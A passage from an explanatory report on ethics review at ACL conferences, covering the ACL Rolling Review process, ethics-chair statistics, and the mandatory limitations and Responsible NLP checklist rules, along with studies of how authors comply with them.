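Benotti became a co-chair in May 2024, exchanging roles with Tsvetkov. The other members' terms ended that autumn, and because recruitment was delayed, the three co-chairs ran the committee alone for two months. Six new members joined in January 2025, including Margot Mieskes, who had presented a paper in Valencia, and Alvin Grissom II, who had served on NAACL's 2021 ethics committee.

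By January 2026, Zhijing Jin and Aurélie Névéol had replaced Fort and Benotti as co-chairs. The ACL Ethics Committee now also includes Monojit Choudhury, who co-wrote the study that measured how rarely NLP papers reported approval from an ethics board. Kan is the only founding member still on it, and Mieskes is its clearest remaining link to the workshop.

The ACL Ethics Committee's recent work has mostly been educational. According to its *2026Q1 Reports* (2026), the committee updated its reading list and website, published teaching material from a tutorial at ACL 2025, and helped choose the winner of a social impact award at EACL 2026. It also advised on the licence for a collection of ARR reviews.

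### How a paper passes through ethics review

Under ACL Rolling Review (ARR), authors submit a paper to a reviewing cycle instead of directly to a conference. According to the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, each paper receives three reviews and a meta-review, in which the area chair summarises the reviews. Some papers also receive an ethics review. The authors then commit the reviewed paper to a conference, whose program chairs decide whether to accept it. In February 2025, the Exec approved five cycles a year and moved decisions about Findings papers into ARR.

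ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* contain a useful example. The authors of an imaginary paper give false information to get an account on a website, copy private posts and release them with the usernames still attached. They have permission from neither the site nor its users. Such a paper would go through five steps:

1. The area chair flags the paper early in the cycle, or a reviewer flags it later, and gives a brief reason. The reviewing software emails all the ethics chairs.
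2. One ethics chair takes charge of the paper and checks the reason, looking at the abstract or the paper if necessary. Missing consent alone might not justify an ethics review, because an ordinary reviewer can ask the authors about it. The deception and the release of private data are stronger grounds.
3. The chair assigns one ethics reviewer, who reads the paper, any supplementary material and the authors' checklist. In the example, the reviewer cites the code's principles on privacy and authorised access. The authors should document any permission they obtained and explain how they will remove personal information before releasing the data.
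4. The area chair can take the ethics review into account in the meta-review. Once the authors have committed the paper to a conference, its ethics chairs make a recommendation to the program chairs.
5. The program chairs accept the paper, accept it conditionally or reject it. If they set conditions, someone must check the final version before publication.

Several of these practices come from the 2021 reviews. Bender and Fort wrote their NAACL report partly to help ARR, and the ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* repeats their advice to choose ethics reviewers from a different country than the authors. It also repeats two points from the ACL-IJCNLP chairs, who proposed term limits and insisted that ordinary reviewers and area chairs may themselves reject a paper on ethical grounds. But ARR assigns one ethics reviewer to a paper, while NAACL assigned two, which halves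 the labour and leaves more to one person's judgement.

### Why reviewers must refer to the code

ARR tells ethics reviewers to describe each concern in terms of the code of ethics and to suggest how the authors could address it. A reviewer who cannot connect a concern to the code should consider whether the research community agrees that it is a problem. Reviewers should not apply the laws or customs of one country, since the authors may work in another.

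In one of the sample reviews that ARR presents as mistakes, a reviewer complains that annotators earned less than £8.91 an hour, the minimum wage in the United Kingdom. The reviewer quotes the code, which asks leaders to improve "the quality of working life", but measures compliance by a British standard. ARR suggests asking whether the annotators received a local living minimum wage.

In the second, a reviewer objects that the authors did not document approval from an institutional review board (IRB). The term is American, so a lack of IRB approval proves little about research done elsewhere. The reviewer could ask whether the authors had worked with any ethics board, particularly if the study involved people in a sensitive setting such as medical care.

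The rule partly answers Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's concern about differing moral traditions, but it does not adopt their permissive default. ARR approves of another sample review, which criticises a system that could reveal or wrongly suggest that someone is gay or transgender. Some countries punish people for being gay or transgender, but ARR does not treat their laws as a reason to accept the risk. ARR suggests that the reviewer could refer the authors to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

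ARR defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research in the field. A weakness of this definition is that the norms themselves can be bad. Very low pay was common when Fort and colleagues criticised Mechanical Turk in 2011, and a reviewer who followed the definition strictly might have let such pay pass. ARR adds that norms evolve and that the code governs acceptable practice, so a reviewer could still object. But the code's principles are broad, and two reviewers can cite the same one and disagree about what it requires.

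### The figures since EMNLP 2021

Ethics chairs report their own figures in the ACL table that also covers the first reviews. These are all the later conferences for which they have entered numbers:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
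| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The record is incomplete. The entries for ACL 2022, ACL 2023, NAACL 2022 and NAACL 2024 have no figures, and EMNLP 2025 has no entry. Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The EMNLP 2021 entry lists 145 papers as conditionally accepted but only 76 as reviewed, which is impossible unless the chairs used the columns differently or someone entered the figures in the wrong order.

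The EMNLP 2023 chairs list two rejections but say that no paper ultimately failed for ethical reasons. They also list 55 conditional acceptances, 13 papers without ethical problems, and 13 that authors withdrew or the conference rejected without full review. With the two rejections, these account for all 83 papers, so the two were probably recommendations that did not become final decisions.

The meaning of "conditional acceptance" also varies. The ACL 2024 figure includes papers with minor issues. The EMNLP 2022 chairs counted only the 15 papers whose changes they would check, and left out another 29 that received ethics comments nobody enforced. The ACL 2025 figures don't account for 16 of the reviewed papers, even after adding the 24 with no real issues and the 68 with minor ones.

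Despite these problems, the table suggests that ethics reviewers ask for changes far more often than they recommend rejection. The ten rejections at ACL 2025 are the most in any entry, but the table does not show whether the papers were worse, the chairs were stricter or the conference was larger.

The zeros for EACL 2026 may reflect poor communication more than an absence of problems. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* makes ethics chairs responsible for sending program chairs clear and timely recommendations. Nedjma Ousidhoum, the EACL ethics chair, first met the program chairs after they had sent out the acceptance notices, and they told Ousidhoum that they had not accepted any papers conditionally. Some area chairs may still have used the ethics reviews in their recommendations, but the table would not show this.

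### False flags and workload

Many flags are mistakes. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), then ARR's ethics chairs, reported in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that "a huge majority" came with no reason, or with an entry such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Other reviewers flagged papers because the authors had left out an ethical considerations section, which is optional, or had filled in the checklist badly. Alikhani and Prabhakaran told reviewers to raise these problems with the area chair instead.

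They also corrected the belief that certain subjects automatically need ethics review. A paper may use human annotators, study misinformation or deal with medicine without creating a special risk. Reviewers need a specific reason to flag any paper, even one about NLP ethics. For example, a flag makes sense if annotators must read traumatic material and the authors do not explain how the annotators were protected.

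At ACL 2024 and EMNLP 2024 combined, about one flagged paper in six received an ethics review. The proportion rose to 59% at ACL 2025 and was 50% at EACL 2026. Better flagging may explain some of the change, but chairs may also have counted reviews differently. Because flags are discouraged, ordinary reviewers now have to deal with many consent and copyright problems themselves, and some will lack the knowledge to do it well.

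The amount of ethics review work is growing with the number of submissions. The ACL Ethics Committee estimates that about 4% of ARR submissions have received a full ethics review, and recommends planning for 5%. At 4%, 5,000 submissions would require 200 reviews. ARR would need 80 ethics reviewers if each handled 2.5 papers, the average the committee assumes. But the committee's recruitment formula for chairs produces only 40 to 60 reviewers, who would have to review an average of 3.3 to 5 papers each. The recommended maximum is two to four, depending on the cycle.

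Ethics chairs also spend time on administration. They still copy flagged papers into a shared spreadsheet, remove duplicates and email late reviewers, much as the ACL-IJCNLP chairs did in 2021. The ACL Ethics Committee says on its website that the field is "sorely lacking in enough manpower" for all the ethics reviewing it would like to do, and offers self-guided exercises in the hope that more people will volunteer.

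## What authors must now report, and what has changed in papers

Few papers receive a full ethics review, but all authors must follow the disclosure rules. In 2026, authors must describe the limitations of their work and complete a checklist on responsible research. An ethics section is optional.

### From a request to a requirement

The EMNLP 2020 organisers asked authors to discuss ethical issues only where a paper might raise them, and the NAACL 2021 organisers added space for an optional section. The ACL-IJCNLP 2021 organisers kept the section optional but pressed authors harder to write one. In their ethics FAQ, they advised anyone unsure to include a section and warned that papers that raised ethical issues without discussing them were likely to fail. A few sentences could be enough, and authors could put them elsewhere in the paper if they fitted better there.

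The limitations section became compulsory at EMNLP 2022, for papers due on 24 June 2022. It had to carry the title "Limitations" and did not count towards the page limit. The organisers said they would reject any paper without one before review. Authors whose papers had already been through ARR had to add the section too. ACL 2023 had the same requirement, and ARR adopted it in December 2023, according to Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*

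These are the rules in the 2026 call for papers from ACL Rolling Review:

| What authors provide | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations section | Required | Rejection without review if it is missing |
| Responsible NLP checklist | Required | Possible rejection without review if answers are wrong, incomplete or misleading |
| Ethical considerations section | Encouraged | None for leaving it out |

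The ethics section is optional, but ARR can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The limitations section may contain only limitations, and authors who use it for extra experiments or results risk rejection.

A missing ethics section does not by itself justify a full ethics review. The ACL Ethics Committee still suggests that ethics chairs leave a short note in such cases, so that the authors and the person who flagged the paper know someone has considered the issue.

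### The Responsible NLP checklist

The program chairs of NAACL 2022, Marine Carpuat, Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and Ivan Vladimir Meza Ruiz, developed the checklist with Jesse Dodge and ARR's editors in chief. Anna Rogers, the ACL Ethics Committee and Margot Mieskes, who had proposed a checklist on data at the Valencia workshop, also contributed. They drew on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, a reproducibility list based on Dodge's work, and a list on responsible data use by Rogers, Timothy Baldwin and Kobi Leins.

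ARR had previously encouraged authors to complete separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility. In December 2021, it made the new checklist compulsory (ACL Rolling Review, *Arr Changes December*, 2021). Authors uploaded their answers as a PDF until February 2024 and have since entered them in the submission form. Rogers revised the questions later that year.

The current version from ACL Rolling Review has 18 detailed questions in five parts:

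- *Every paper.* Did the authors describe the limitations and potential risks of their work? The examples of risk include disinformation, surveillance and the environmental cost of training huge models. For overgeneralisation and exposure, ARR refers authors to Hovy and Spruit's 2016 paper.
- *Data, code and models.* Did the authors credit the creators, discuss licences and intended uses, and check for personal information or offensive content? Did they document which languages and groups of people the data covers, and how large the dataset is?
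- *Computational experiments.* How large were the models, and how much computing did all the experiments take, including unsuccessful ones? What settings did the authors use, and do the results come from a single run?
- *Annotators and other participants.* What instructions did people receive? How did the authors recruit them, obtain their consent and decide on fair pay? Did an ethics board approve the data collection, and who were the annotators?
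- *AI assistants.* Did the authors use a chatbot or similar tool for research, coding or writing, and did they disclose it? Simple spelling and grammar checkers do not count.

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". After a "yes", they must name the section of the paper that contains the information. After a "no", they must give a reason or supply what is missing. ARR accepts, for instance, that authors may have been unable to find a dataset's licence. ARR does not reject a paper because of a justified "no", but it does reject papers whose authors systematically fail to name sections or give reasons.

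Reviewers see authors' answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist and use them as one factor in their evaluation. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that readers would also see the answers for accepted papers. The organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully if their answers were public. Access to the answers was not entirely new, since researchers had already compiled 1,975 sets from ACL 2023.

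### Consistency or box-ticking?

The NAACL 2022 program chairs explained in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that previous organisers had wanted clearer, more consistent and earlier flags. They thought ethics "should not come as an afterthought", in a process separate from technical review. ARR also replaced the one ethics question on its review form with three, so that chairs could better judge which papers to send to ethics reviewers.

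The ACL Ethics Committee, by contrast, had kept checklists out of its own guidelines for fear of authors "blindly following" them.

The two positions are partly compatible, because the checklist mainly covers what authors have reported. Researchers who paid their annotators very little can truthfully answer that they stated the wage. This at least lets a reviewer see the wage and object to it. But the checklist can only influence the research itself if authors read it in time. ACL Rolling Review tells them to consult it as early as possible, since approval from an ethics board has to come at the very beginning of a project.

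According to *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024), authors often complete the checklist at the last moment, although the paper gives no figures. It presents a tool that uses a language model to search a paper and help authors draft their answers. In a test with 13 users, 92% found the tool useful and easy to use. Such a tool could point out missing information, but it also makes it easier to complete the checklist without thinking about the questions.

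### More ethics sections, many of them disclaimers

In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, Benotti and Blackburn (2022) searched the long papers from two ACL conferences for section titles such as "Ethical Considerations" and "Broader impact statement". The share of papers with such a section rose from 15.7% in 2021 (90 of 572) to 23.3% in 2022 (141 of 604).

Benotti and Blackburn read the 90 sections from 2021 and recorded which subjects the authors mentioned, without judging how well they discussed them. About 74% described benefits, 52% described possible harms and 23% described harms to vulnerable groups. A fifth covered none of these. Most of that fifth were what Benotti and Blackburn call disclaimers, which said that the work carried no risks, that the authors had paid crowdworkers fairly, or that a board had approved the research. Benotti and Blackburn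 did not object to disclaimers as such, but feared that they could become a template for new PhD students.

Ethics reviewers had examined 48 of the 90 papers, and the sections in these papers were longer and more likely to mention harm:

| | With ethics review | Without ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 46 lines | 26 lines |
| Mention benefits | 78% | 72% |
| Mention harms | 69% | 43% |
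| Mention harms to vulnerable groups | 38% | 12% |

Benotti and Blackburn suggest that ethics review may help authors think more deeply, though they doubt that forcing everyone to write a section would be useful. Part of the difference must come from selection, because reviewers flag papers in which they already see a possible harm. Ethics reviewers could also make acceptance depend on a fuller discussion. The comparison is good evidence that review changes what authors write, but weaker evidence that it changes what they think. (Benotti and Blackburn also date the first ethics review in NLP to NAACL 2021, a common mistake that overlooks EMNLP 2020.)

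A larger collection contains even more disclaimers. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, extracted 480 ethics statements from 2022 and 1,100 from 2023. Two annotators sorted them into lists of concerns, actions the authors had taken, suggestions, disclaimers and mixtures of these. Most of the 2023 statements contained disclaimers, and in more than a third of the papers the authors identified no ethical concern. The concerns they named most often were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact.

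Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people about language technology. Members of the public shared many of the researchers' concerns but added others, such as unemployment, dependence on AI and loss of control over it. The team recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, and most were between 20 and 40, so the sample does not represent the general public. Still, the results suggest that authors who choose from the field's usual list of concerns may overlook things that worry other people.

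One response was a tutorial at ACL 2025, *Navigating Ethical Challenges in NLP* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025), which covered how to write an ethical considerations section and when to flag a paper.

### Limitations sections after the 2022 rule

The mandatory limitations section had a much larger and faster effect. Thaeprasit and colleagues collected 16,067 of these sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share jumped to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, the first conference to impose the penalty, and reached 100% at EMNLP 2025. The rule is the only explanation that fits such a sudden change.

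The requirement to include a limitations section was not fully enforced at first. EMNLP 2022 published 30 papers without one, although 20 of them discussed limitations elsewhere. Across the seven conferences from EMNLP 2022 to EMNLP 2025, 95 of 15,944 papers broke the rule.

The content of limitations sections is harder to assess. Thaeprasit and colleagues classified it with a language model, after comparing the model's labels with those of human coders on a sample of 150 papers. The median section has only about 140 to 150 words, but sections covered an average of three kinds of limitation at EMNLP 2025, up from fewer than two at ACL 2020. The most common kind concerns scope, such as testing only small models or a few languages, and appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and more than 65% in 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues do not attribute this increase to the rule, since large language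 models spread through the field in the same years and left many researchers unable to test the largest systems.

Some authors comply in a way that hides the limitation. In 90 papers from 2025, they wrote only about future work, for instance that extending a method to other languages "remains an area for future exploration", without saying that they had not tested those languages. More often, authors state a limitation and then soften it with future plans or an excuse. A hurried reader could miss the problem in either case, though neither habit makes a disclosure false. Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge that their study captures "what is said rather than what is true".

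### How authors answer the checklist

The older reproducibility checklist, which EMNLP introduced in 2020, had already attracted careless answers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) studied the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences. At EMNLP 2020, at least 134 submissions (4.5%) had the same answer to every question. Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, perhaps because careful authors also write better papers. But authors who know about this pattern have a reason to answer "yes" whenever they can.

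*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the newer checklist using the public answers for all 3,214 main and Findings papers at EMNLP 2025. It reports that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" is too strong, because only 223 of the 1,809 main-track papers had a "no" answer to the risk question, so most of the 53% probably answered "not applicable". ARR expects many papers to be basic research without a particular application. Still, the question applies to every submission, and it is unlikely that half the papers at a major conference have no risks worth mentioning.

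Jinnath and Zhao also looked at 2,074 "no" answers that required a reason. In 44.9% of them, the authors wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Jinnath and Zhao admit that length is a crude test of quality, because a short reason can be good. The 213 missing reasons are clearer failures. On the question about risks, about one in six "no" answers gave no reason.

Contradictory answers are the strongest evidence that authors complete the checklist carelessly. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%) and 18.1% of Findings papers, authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used any data or code, and then "yes" to a detailed question that depended on it. (The abstract gives 6% for all checklists, which does not match these figures.) All these papers appeared at the conference, even though ARR can reject papers for incorrect answers. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form disable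 the detailed questions after a general "no" and block empty justifications, both of which would be easy changes.

A "yes" is not always reliable. Some authors answered that they had discussed risks and cited their limitations section, but Jinnath and Zhao found only technical shortcomings there. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check how often the cited sections answered the questions, so the share of accurate "yes" answers is unknown.

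### Has research practice changed?

The studies above measure what authors disclose. Approval from an ethics board is closer to research practice, because researchers must seek it before they write the paper. Santy and colleagues counted few mentions of approval, but these had been increasing since 2016, before the ACL had a code of ethics or any ethics review, so the new rules cannot have started the rise.

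Santy and colleagues also made a comparison with NeurIPS. After impact statements became compulsory there, the share of papers containing words related to ethics rose steeply, but mentions of approval rose only slightly. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, about 35% of papers mentioned approval or consent forms. Most CHI papers include a study with users, so NLP papers would be expected to have a lower figure. But at ACL 2020, only one of 42 papers on datasets and evaluation had obtained approval. Santy and colleagues suggested repeating the study after a few years, and the public checklists now include a question about approval.

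*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a large study of papers from 2018 to 2025, found that authors often give too little information about annotators' pay, backgrounds and training, even though the checklist has asked about pay and backgrounds since the 2022 conferences. The researchers do not conclude that annotators went unpaid or untrained, since authors may have left the information out. To find out whether annotators are better paid than in 2011, researchers would have to ask them or examine payment records.
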